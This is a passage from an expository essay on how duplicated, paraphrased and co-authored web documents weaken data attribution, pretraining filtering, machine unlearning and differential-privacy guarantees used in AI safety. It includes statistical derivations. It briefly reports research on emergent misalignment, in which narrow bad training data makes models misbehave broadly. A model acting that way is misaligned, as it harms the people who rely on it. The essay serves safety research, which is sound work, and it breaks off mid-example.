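# Dependent training data and the reliability of data attribution, filtering and removal in AI safety

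## Data interventions in AI safety and the assumption of independent data

A large language model learns to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to fit an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. What the model can do, and much of how it behaves, depends on these documents, so developers who want a safer model often start with the data. They trace an unwanted behaviour to the documents that caused it, keep dangerous documents out of training, or try to remove a document's effect from a finished model. These are data interventions, which are deliberate changes to training data, or to its effect on a model, that aim to change what the model does.

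Nearly all of this work treats documents one at a time. Researchers score individual documents, filters keep or reject them, and deletion requests list them. But documents on the web often share content or an author. One news-agency report can appear on hundreds of sites, lecture notes and forum answers reword textbook explanations, and a prolific author may account for thousands of pages. How well safety claims hold up when documents overlap in these ways is largely a statistical question. Statisticians developed much of the theory needed to answer it long before language models existed, to study patients who share a doctor and pupils who share a classroom.

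### Attribution, filtering and removal

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to something a model does. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into choosing which behaviour to explain, which unit of data to credit, and how to measure the influence of one on the other. The unit can be as small as a token (a word or a fragment of one) or as large as a whole dataset, but the vast majority of the literature credits single training samples. Safety researchers have used attribution to study emergent misalignment, in which a model given further training on narrow bad material, such as wrong advice, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Concept Influence* (2026), small subsets of the training data drove much of the bad behaviour, and removing them reduced it. Similarly, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*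 (2026), training on examples with high attribution scores produced more misalignment, and training on low-scoring ones produced less. The safety claim is therefore that these documents caused the behaviour and that the model would behave better without them. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* concedes that its scores don't measure how training examples interact, and one would expect documents that repeat each other to interact.

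Developers who filter training data screen every candidate document before training and remove those that look dangerous. The claim is that nobody can extract knowledge a model never learned, even with full access to its parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons expertise. The first stage of its filter flagged documents containing two or more terms from a blocklist, and about 92% of pretraining documents passed. A small classifier could then assess the flagged documents by meaning and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, over ten times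 what earlier safeguards withstood, with no observed damage to unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment at Anthropic, with a classifier that scored each document for harmfulness. They report a 33% relative reduction on a test of harmful capabilities. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on multiple-choice questions where guessing gets 25%, so even the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance. Their work also suggests that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made a worse filter once the team added it to the pipeline, possibly because real web documents differ from artificial ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that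 most frontier laboratories now do some basic filtering. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material on its 2025 open-weights model, according to a model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

Machine unlearning, the field that studies removing data's influence after training, was initially motivated by the right to erasure in European data-protection law. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can find one document's contribution among a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. A developer can, however, train a new model without the document. Exact unlearning produces a model drawn from the same distribution as one trained without the chosen records. Full retraining achieves this, and some procedures achieve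 it with less retraining. Inexact methods alter the existing parameters and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result probably resembles a retrained model. The safety claim is that the model no longer retains what it learned from the deleted records. Bogen and colleagues are sceptical of extending this claim very far. A developer can remove a particular paper on designing novel viruses, but a model may have learned "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as a pattern across many documents, which cannot be specified in a deletion request.

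### Independent data and exchangeable data

The simplest assumption about a dataset is that its items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each item comes from the same distribution, and knowing some items doesn't help you predict the others. Rolls of a die meet both conditions, but web documents aren't independent, because anyone who has seen one copy of a page can predict the next copy word for word.

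Exchangeability asks for less. By the definition that Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, gives, random variables W₁, …, Wₙ are exchangeable if, for every reordering π of the indices,

(W₁, …, Wₙ) has the same joint distribution as (W_π(1), …, W_π(n)).

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so their order carries no information. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, and exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent. Kuchibhotla's example is Wᵢ = Xᵢ + Z, where the Xᵢ are i.i.d. and Z is a single random quantity. The Wᵢ are exchangeable, but they are dependent because they all include Z.

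Suppose, for example, that a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it repeatedly. Any single toss has a 50% chance of heads. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.045, and so does every other ordering of two heads and one tail, so the tosses are exchangeable. But they are far from independent. After one head, the chance of a second head is 82%, because the first head is strong evidence about which coin was drawn. The correlation between any two tosses is 0.64, however far apart they are.

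The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence works like this bag. In the usual verbal statement, which *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) repeats, such a sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. For variables that take only the values 0 and 1, the form that *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) treats, there is a probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every N and every choice of values,

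P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_N = x_N) = ∫₀¹ p^s (1 − p)^(N − s) dμ(p), where s = x₁ + … + x_N.

The part inside the integral is the probability of the sequence for a coin with a known chance p of heads. The integral averages over coins, with μ as the contents of the bag; in the example, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. De Finetti published this case in 1931 and extended it to real-valued variables in 1937, by the account in *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009). In the general version a whole random distribution Q takes the place of the number p:

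P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ) = ∫ Q(A₁) · … · Q(Aₙ) dμ(Q).

When items in an infinite exchangeable sequence depend on one another, the dependence comes from a hidden variable that they all share, and the items are independent once that variable is fixed.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and you draw both. The two draws are exchangeable, since red-blue and blue-red are equally likely, but the first draw determines the second, and their correlation is −1. A mixture of i.i.d. sequences cannot produce this result, because the correlation between its draws is never negative. Training sets are finite, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover them, but the difference is negligible for a modest sample from a very large collection.

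Developers usually shuffle their documents before training. A uniformly random shuffle makes any collection exchangeable, even one that contains copies, but it does not make the documents independent. Checking only that the data is in random order therefore cannot establish independence.

### Documents in clusters

Dependence on the web is local. Documents fall into groups that share content, an author or a source, so a single hidden quantity shared by the entire web is too crude a model. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study data with this grouped structure in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Their main example is a survey that samples classrooms in a city and then several children from each classroom. They assume that the joint distribution stays the same when whole groups are swapped, or when members of the same group are swapped. It can change when a child from one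 classroom is swapped with a child from another while the rest stay in place. The same is true of web text. If documents 1 and 2 are copies and document 3 is unrelated, swapping 2 and 3 changes the joint distribution because the first two documents no longer match.

Lee and colleagues call this hierarchical exchangeability. Partial exchangeability is an older name that is used more loosely. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), it covers only the swaps within groups, so pupils are interchangeable inside a school but the schools may differ in any way. The version with both swaps is the useful one for documents, because without some symmetry between clusters there is no reason to expect anything learned from old clusters to hold for a new one. Both versions are weaker than full exchangeability, as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes for the version with both swaps.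 One way to produce data of this kind is to draw a source at random, draw the number of documents it contributes, and then draw that many documents independently from the source's own distribution.

The loss of full exchangeability breaks guarantees that people rely on. Conformal prediction, for example, puts an interval around any model's prediction that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution, as long as the data are exchangeable. With clustered data, the standard proof no longer applies. Lee and colleagues fix this by giving every cluster the same total weight and dividing that weight among its members. This restores the coverage guarantee for a new item from a new cluster. If scores from different clusters never tie, coverage also exceeds 1 − α by at most 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of clusters set aside to calibrate the interval. This bound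 depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of items, so it is the same for 500 clusters whether they contain 1,000 documents or 10,000.

That result is one instance of an old problem in survey research and medicine, and the usual tools for it are three quantities. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of total variation that lies between clusters:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

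where σ_b² is the variance between clusters and σ_w² the variance within them. If each cluster has its own Z in Kuchibhotla's sum Wᵢ = Xᵢ + Z, then ρ is exactly the correlation between two members of the same cluster. At ρ = 0 the clusters are irrelevant. At ρ = 1 the members are identical, and, as Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, observe, there is then no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

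The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. For clusters of equal size m it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

a formula that *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives to researchers who need to know how many extra students to recruit. It follows from counting. The variance of an average depends on the covariance of every pair of items, including each item with itself. An item contributes its own variance once, plus ρ times that variance for each of its m − 1 cluster-mates, and nothing for items in other clusters. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would yield the same precision.

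A dataset of 10,000 documents in clusters of 20, with ρ = 0.5, has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 and an effective sample size of 10,000 / 10.5, or about 952. Error bars that ignore the clusters are too narrow by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. Collecting more documents from the same 500 clusters barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 500 / 0.5 = 1,000 no matter how many documents each cluster contains. Other values of ρ give very different effective sample sizes for the same 10,000 documents.

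| Intraclass correlation ρ | Design effect (m = 20) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.0185 | 1.35 | about 7,400 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | about 2,083 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | about 952 |
| 1 | 20 | 500 |

The second row uses a measured value of ρ, the median of 0.0185 that Littenberg and MacLean found across 112 characteristics of adults with diabetes in 73 medical practices. Patients in the same practice were typically only slightly more alike than patients from different practices. Copies of a web page are nearly identical, so their ρ is close to 1 on almost any measure.

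Applying these formulas to training data calls for two cautions. First, ρ varies with what is measured, even within one collection. In the same Vermont practices, it was 0.288 for whether a patient's kidney test was up to date, which depends heavily on the practice, and under 0.001 for whether the patient had arthritis. A set of web documents will likewise have one ρ for writing style, another for the presence of virology terms and another for the loss a model assigns to the documents, so a corpus has no single effective size. Second, web clusters vary in size. The usual advice is to use the mean cluster size, or the largest as a conservative choice, but neither works well when one sentence in the web corpus C4 recurs more than 60,000 times.

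The second caution is that the design effect describes averages. It applies directly to an audit that estimates what fraction of a corpus is harmful, or to the error bar on a test score. A trained model is a far more complicated function of its data, so the formula can at best guide intuition about it.

### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

In data attribution, the standard definition of a document's contribution is counterfactual. It is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's behaviour when developers retrain it without that document. This effect is f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂), where θ̂ is the trained parameters, θ̂₋z is the parameters after retraining without document z, and f measures the behaviour as a number, for example the model's loss (its prediction error) on a particular answer.

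Computing it for every document would take as many training runs as there are documents. Influence functions, which began in the robust statistics of the 1970s, avoid the retraining. Deng and colleagues set out the derivation. Add a small extra weight ε to document z in the training objective and ask how the best parameters shift as ε moves away from zero. Calculus gives the rate of that shift. Removing the document amounts to ε = −1/n, where n is the number of training documents, so multiplying the rate by −1/n approximates the change in parameters, and the chain rule turns that into a change in behaviour:

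f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

The first factor after 1/n, ∇f(θ̂), is the query gradient, which measures how the behaviour would respond to a small change in each parameter. The last, ∇ℓ(z; θ̂), is the training gradient, which measures how the loss on document z would respond. If the two gradients are unrelated, the document has little bearing on the behaviour. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing a document moves the model very little in directions where the rest of the data constrains the parameters tightly, because the curvature there is high and H⁻¹ is small. A training gradient of the same size has a large effect in directions that the rest of the data constrains only weakly.

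As a simple example of the formula, let the model be the mean θ̂ of n numbers, fitted by squared error, and let the behaviour be the mean itself. The formula gives (θ̂ − z)/n as the change in the mean when the number z is deleted. The true change is (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1). With a thousand numbers, the two differ by 0.1%.

Sign conventions differ between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the formula for adding weight to a document, which has a minus sign in front and no 1/n factor. When the behaviour is test loss, a helpful document therefore has a negative score under that convention and a positive score in the removal form above.

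The derivation assumes a loss surface with a single lowest point and a model trained all the way down to it. Neural networks, including language models, meet neither condition, so in practice researchers replace the Hessian with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant along its diagonal. Inverting the matrix for a model with p parameters also takes on the order of p³ operations, which is impractical when p runs to billions. Practical methods instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ with the query gradient once, then compare the result with each training gradient. Deng and colleagues also cite work showing that, in deep networks, the scores approximate a somewhat different quantity from true leave-one-out retraining. Influence scores are still useful, and both 2026 experiments on emergent misalignment used them to produce real changes in behaviour. But the scores are estimates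 built on other approximations, and retraining is the way to check them.

Even a perfect estimate of one document's influence would measure only the effect of removing that document while all the others stay in place. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that there could be a cluster of points whose removal would change the model, even though removing any one of them would hardly change it. The effect of removing the whole set is called the group effect, and it is usually what a developer needs to estimate to learn whether the model would behave better without some body of text.

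### Copying, paraphrase and shared authorship

Web documents depend on one another in at least three ways, which differ in what the documents share and in how easy that is to detect.

Copying is the most obvious form of dependence. Mirrored pages, syndicated news, licence texts and cookie notices repeat the same words, sometimes with small edits that make them near-duplicates. Software can find these copies by comparing strings of characters, and developers routinely remove many of them; O'Brien and colleagues trained on a deduplicated corpus. Paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words. A translation, a summary or a student's rewritten notes can teach a model the same fact as the original while sharing almost no phrases with it. String comparison misses these semantic duplicates. To find them, developers have to compare meanings and decide how similar two texts must be to count as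 duplicates.

Shared authorship is subtler, because documents by the same person or institution may have no words or content in common, yet share habits of style, favourite sources, beliefs and mistakes. Koh and colleagues studied MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, and estimated how much each worker's examples, taken as a group, influenced the model. This influence had no correlation with how many examples the worker had contributed. The size of such a group can therefore be a poor guide to its effect, and counting examples per worker would not have identified the most influential workers. On the open web, counting documents by author is often impossible because many pages have no reliable author information.

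These kinds of dependence also group the same documents in different ways. A wire report is related to its copies, to its paraphrases and to everything else the same reporter wrote. Partial exchangeability, as Lee and colleagues define it, assigns each item to exactly one group. Anyone who clusters web text therefore has to choose which kind of dependence the clusters capture, and some dependence will always remain between them.

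There are three views of what this means for safety claims. The record-level view is that guarantees about single records hold however dependent the data are, and that people should read them exactly as written. Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the outcome of training, is the standard example of such a guarantee. The cluster-level view is that a single record is the wrong unit for web text, and that researchers should compute scores, guarantees and error bars for clusters of related documents. The behaviour-level view is that no grouping of documents is enough, because a model can piece together the same knowledge from text that no cluster would contain, so safety claims must rest on tests of the model itself.

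## The view that record-level guarantees hold whatever the data

Defenders of this view argue that dependent data cannot invalidate record-level guarantees, because no one assumed independent data in deriving them. Their strongest example is differential privacy, where researchers have debated this point since 2011.

### A bound for every pair of neighbouring datasets

Differential privacy applies to a mechanism, which is any randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and produces an output. For a language model, training is the mechanism and the finished model is the output. Two datasets are neighbours if one consists of the other plus a single extra record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, call a mechanism M ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring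 datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, for example, adding or removing one record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The datasets x and x′ are fixed lists, and the bound must hold for every neighbouring pair, including pairs whose records are all copies of one page. The definition includes no distribution over data, so it cannot depend on records being independent.

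The standard example is a mechanism that counts the records with some property and adds random noise y with density proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One extra record changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the density at any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, whether or not the records are related. The same bound applies to anything computed from the output. If a developer trains a model with this kind of guarantee, the bound therefore covers every answer the model later gives, as long as the prompts don't themselves draw on the training data.

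### The dispute over independent records

Many researchers have nevertheless written that differential privacy assumes records are independent. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal made this claim in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post about their 2016 conference paper. They attacked differentially private answers computed from the records of Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, and found they could infer a user's sensitive location by using that user's social ties. They concluded that correlation between records breaks the expected guarantee.

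Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments: "This isn't true." He objected to two statements in the conference paper that differentially private mechanisms assume independent records in order to provide their guarantees, and to a third that the guarantees are valid only if the records are pairwise independent. In McSherry's view, Liu and colleagues wanted a different and stronger guarantee, under which a fact about you stays secret even when withholding your own data would not keep it secret. Differential privacy protects data that comes from a person, but some data about that person comes from other people. Mittal answered that this is the usual situation in practice. Removing your genome from a database may not protect you if a close relative's genome is in it, and engineers often apply differential privacy without checking which kind of secret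 they need to protect.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain how people could disagree like this about a precise definition. They imagine a woman, Ada, and her son, Byron, who both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's record can mean two things for the published result. The causal question is how much the result would change if someone altered Ada's record and left everything else alone. The associative question is how much an observer who sees the result can infer about Ada. Differential privacy answers the causal question:

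P(O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)) ≤ e^ε · P(O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)).

Here O is the output, Dᵢ is record i, and "do" means that someone sets the record by hand. (In this version of the definition neighbours differ in the value of one record, which may be blank. Under the add-or-remove version, replacing a record counts as two steps and the factor is e^(2ε).)

The proof is short, and independence could matter only in the step that averages over the other records. With those records held fixed, the inequality is just the definition. Both sides are then averaged over the possible values of the other records. Setting Ada's record by hand reveals nothing about Byron's, so the averaging weights are the same on both sides and the inequality still holds. An associative version would replace "do" with ordinary conditioning. The weights would then differ unless the records were independent, because seeing Ada's record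 would reveal something about Byron's. The problem also disappears if the observer already knows every record but Ada's, an assumption known as the strong adversary.

Suppose that Byron always has the same status as Ada, that nobody else's status is related to theirs, and that the survey publishes a noisy count with e^ε = 2. Changing Ada's record alone can at most double the probability of any published figure. But if Ada has the disease, the count includes two more positive records than if she doesn't, so the probability of a figure can differ by a factor of four. An observer who started at 50% could end up 80% sure of Ada's status, compared with 67% if only her own record reflected it. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only the effect of changing one record.

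This seems to settle the mathematical question, and Tschantz and colleagues note that both camps already accepted the relevant theorems. The wording of the dispute persists, though. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) still describes the original guarantees as "only meaningful for independent records". *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) is more careful. It treats differential privacy as a property of the mechanism alone, then constructs a case in which a differentially private mechanism leaks a great deal about correlated entries. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, which studies how far a result can change beliefs about an individual, likewise finds that differential privacy limits this change when data are independent but protection can be much worse when they are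 correlated.

The assumptions an inferential guarantee needs depend on the comparison it makes. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), researchers who bound how much an observer's beliefs change from before a release to after it have relied on independent records or a strong adversary. Others compare the observer's beliefs after the release with what they would have been if the person's record had been left out. Differential privacy bounds that difference without either assumption. Critics reply that leaving out one record can be the wrong comparison. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) gives the example of a contagious disease, where one person may have affected every record, so only an empty database would be free of that person's secret.

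The defence doesn't cover every definition used in privacy research. Some weaker definitions count the attacker's uncertainty about the data as part of the protection, so they include a distribution over data. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, shows that correlated data has undesirable consequences for two such definitions, and that a causal variant fixes only the most direct problems. Whether independence matters therefore depends on the particular definition, even within the differential privacy family.

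### Unlearning and certified removal

Exact unlearning has the same logical form. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the unlearned model to have the same distribution as a model trained without the record. This compares a particular training set with and without a particular record.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the retraining needed to delete a record. The developer divides the training data into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Each record is in only one shard, so it can influence only one model. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the parameters before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer returns to the last version saved before that record was added and retrains from there without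 it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases. On the harder ImageNet image-classification task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points.

Bourtoule and colleagues make no assumptions about how the data are distributed within shards or slices. Their guarantee holds for any distribution because the replacement model is trained without the deleted record. If another shard contains a copy of that record, the guarantee still holds, but the combined system can still learn the text from the copy.

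Their estimate of the speed-up does assume that each request is equally likely to hit any shard. If a page had 20 copies scattered at random over 20 shards, a request to delete them all would hit about 13 shards on average, and most of the speed-up from sharding would disappear. Another kind of dependence arises when people choose what to delete after seeing the model. Their requests then depend on the random choices made in training, which can happen even if no two documents resemble each other. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a variant of SISA that adds differential privacy to handle such requests.

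Certified removal allows a small discrepancy between the altered model and a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, write A for the training algorithm and M for the removal procedure, and require that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D \ x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

for every dataset D, every record x in it and every set T of possible models. A differentially private training algorithm meets this requirement with no removal step at all, since no record could have changed the model much. The converse fails. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the closest one, isn't differentially private, but deleting an example from it is trivial.

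For linear models, Guo and colleagues shift the parameters by the record's influence function, which brings them close to where retraining would put them. Being close isn't enough, because even a tiny leftover weight can reveal that a record was once there. They therefore add a random term to the loss during training, which masks the leftover error. The size of that error, measured by the gradient that remains, is at most

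4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C limits the size of any record's gradient, γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes, λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and n is the number of records. The formula contains nothing about how the records relate to one another. After several removals the bound is the single-removal bound times their number, and this worst case covers copies and unrelated records alike. The theorem is for linear models with convex losses, however, so it provides no certificate for editing the full parameters of a language model.

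### Influence as a counterfactual quantity

A leave-one-out effect is also defined on a fixed dataset, with and without one document. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, generalise this. In their account, an influence score has no meaning until someone specifies the behaviour B to measure, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence of example k on the model's behaviour for a query q is then

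I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ_D)],

where θ_D is the model trained on the actual dataset D and θₖ is the model after the intervention. The average E covers randomness in training and evaluation, while D stays fixed. For a leave-one-out effect, the intervention is removal and the process is retraining. Influence functions use a different pair, an infinitesimal increase in the example's weight followed by a local adjustment of the parameters.

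Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on a simple classifier for images of clothing, where they could compute the influences exactly. Changing one choice was enough to change which examples ranked as most influential. Removing an example produced a different ranking from giving it extra weight, and the ranking from a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the one from local re-optimisation. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being inaccurate, because they may be estimating different quantities.

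On the record-level view, duplicates need not corrupt influence scores. If a document has a copy, a near-zero leave-one-out effect can be correct, because removing that document alone would change little. Removing the whole cluster is a different intervention with its own influence. But even when a score is correct, a developer still has to show that the chosen quantity bears on the safety claim. In separate experiments on detecting mislabelled examples and on attribution in language models, Li and colleagues found that the choice of behaviour measure affected how well attribution identified the relevant training examples.

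### Where independence does enter

Developers usually want to claim more than these definitions provide, which often requires an extra assumption. Adding up individual scores is a common example. A developer who plans to remove fifty documents might sum their leave-one-out effects, but the sum equals the group effect only if the documents' effects don't interact. This condition concerns how the model learns rather than whether the documents are statistically independent. Suppose one page contains the first half of a recipe and another the second half, and the model can reproduce the recipe only after training on both. Removing either page lowers the success rate by 1, so the scores add up to −2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. If each page instead contains the full recipe, the sum understates the effect, because each score is 0 but the group effect is −1.

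Standard errors depend on what the developer treats as random. If a developer retrains a model ten times with different random seeds and averages a document's score, the error bar describes variation between training runs. Those runs are independent, however repetitive the corpus is, because the developer seeds each one separately. If the developer instead averages the scores of 10,000 documents to estimate the average for web text in general, they are treating the documents as a sample from a larger population, so the design effect applies in full.

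Experimenters can sometimes create the independence themselves by randomizing. Some attribution methods train many models on random subsets of the data and compare the models that included a document with those that didn't. If the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each document, a document's copies are equally common in both groups on average and can't bias the comparison. Tschantz and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary scientist who flips a coin to decide whether Byron has the disease, so that Byron's status is no longer evidence about Ada's. This design requires no assumption about the corpus, but it measures the document's average effect when a random selection of the other documents is present. If the document has three copies and each coin is fair, at least one copy will be in the training set in seven out of eight runs on average.

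Random sampling can also make an audit's error estimate valid when documents are dependent. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 documents uniformly at random from a very large corpus and finds that 2% are harmful. The standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, even if all the harmful documents are copies of one another, because the corpus is fixed and the randomness comes from the auditor's draw. Clustering matters if the auditor instead draws 50 websites and reads 20 pages from each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to about 1.4 points. Clustering also matters if the auditor applies the 2% estimate to next year's crawl, because a random sample of this year's corpus doesn't cover next year's documents.

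Membership tests try to establish whether a document was in the training data. If a model is differentially private, the definition of differential privacy directly limits how well these tests can work. For two neighbouring datasets, one with the document and one without, a test with a false-positive rate of α can detect the document with probability at most e^ε · α, which is about 13.6% for ε = 1 and α = 5%. This limit holds for any fixed pair of such datasets. Dwork and colleagues also describe a version for guessing the value of a record, but it assumes i.i.d. data.

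Most membership tests on ordinary models have no such guarantee. Typically the tester compares the model's loss on a suspect document with its loss on documents known to be outside the training set. This gives a valid p-value only if the suspect document would be exchangeable with the others had it not been in the training set. A developer can ensure this by holding out documents at random, but an outsider who compares old web pages with newer ones has to assume it, and the assumption will fail if the old pages have copies in the training data and the new ones don't.

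### The record and its content

Proponents of the record-level view accept that its guarantees cover a record and not the information it contains. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this for privacy. In their example, an observer knows that Alice smokes and learns from a differentially private study that smoking is associated with lung disease. The observer concludes that Alice is at high risk, and would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study. To a medical researcher, the study has worked as intended, and McSherry doubts that such an inference violates Alice's privacy.

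For a developer who removes dangerous documents, however, the hazard is the general fact itself, such as how to make a toxin, and it matters little which page the model learned it from. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about copyright, noting that a model retrained without any in-copyright image of Spiderman may still produce pictures that resemble him. Every guarantee above allows this result, and also allows a model to complete a deleted text using what it learned from other documents.

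Web documents also give rise to one another. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a social network in which Bob introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then form their own link. That link would not exist if Bob had never joined, but it remains when his records are deleted. Similarly, a page's summaries and translations would not exist if nobody had written the page, but they remain in a training set when the page is deleted. The causal guarantee covers only the effect of deleting a record. Someone worried about what a differentially private study might reveal gains little by staying out and, as Tschantz and colleagues observe, would have to persuade other people to stay out too. A developer controls the whole training set, so they can also remove the related documents if someone can find them.

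## The view that guarantees should cover clusters of related documents

If a training set contains a dangerous page and ten copies of it, a guarantee about one of them is of little use to a developer who wants to remove the content. The cluster-level view is that the developer should treat all eleven pages as one item and ask for guarantees, scores and error bars that cover them together. Privacy researchers worked out much of the mathematics for this, and began by asking whether a guarantee could cover every possible relationship between records at once.

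### Why some assumption about dependence is unavoidable

No useful mechanism can offer such a guarantee. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, trace this result to the "no free lunch" argument they made in 2011. Suppose a hospital wants to keep Bob's record secret from every possible observer, whatever the observer believes about how records are related. One such observer is certain that the dataset is either x or x′, which differ in Bob's record and perhaps in everything else. If this observer works out which dataset it is, they also learn Bob's record. Protecting Bob therefore requires

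P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

for this pair, where M is the mechanism and S is any set of outputs. Any two different datasets differ in somebody's record, so the inequality has to hold for every pair of datasets, and not only for neighbours. Kifer and Machanavajjhala compare a table that contains Bob and no cancer patients with one that omits Bob and contains 10,000 cancer patients. If a mechanism gives almost the same results for both, nobody can use it to estimate the number of cancer patients. Under the same condition, a language model would come out of training almost the same whatever text the developer used, so it would learn almost nothing.

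Anyone who wants to limit what observers can infer must therefore say which relationships between records to allow for. The causal reading of differential privacy avoids this choice by limiting only the effect of a single record. But Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that this reading no longer applies once one treats the dataset as a random draw.

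Pufferfish is a framework for writing the assumptions down. Its user specifies a list of potential secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer should be unable to tell apart, and a set of distributions θ that could plausibly have produced the data. A mechanism then satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every such pair (sᵢ, sⱼ), every θ under which both secrets are possible, and every output ω,

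P(M(Data) = ω | sᵢ, θ) ≤ e^ε · P(M(Data) = ω | sⱼ, θ),

and the same holds with the secrets swapped. The dataset is now random, so these probabilities include uncertainty about all the other records. By Bayes' rule, the output can change an observer's odds between the two secrets by at most a factor of e^ε. A developer could make the secret "the corpus contains this news report in some form", and choose distributions in which one copy makes others likely.

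Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish, equivalent to it when the secrets concern one person's record and the distributions are exactly those with independent records. If the set of distributions also includes one with correlated records, the equivalence fails at the same ε. In the abstract of an earlier version, *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy*, they wrote that they prove that "differential privacy assumes independence between records". The later abstract instead describes a connection to "attackers who believe that the data records are independent". The later wording fits the theorems better, because they assume independence only in the observer's beliefs.

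### From correlated records to group privacy

How much a bound weakens depends on how strong the correlation is. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal give an example with two records in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, the conference paper that McSherry criticised. D₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and D₂ = 0.5D₁ + 0.5X, where X is also uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of D₁. The mechanism publishes D₁ + D₂ plus noise y with density proportional to exp(−ε|y|).

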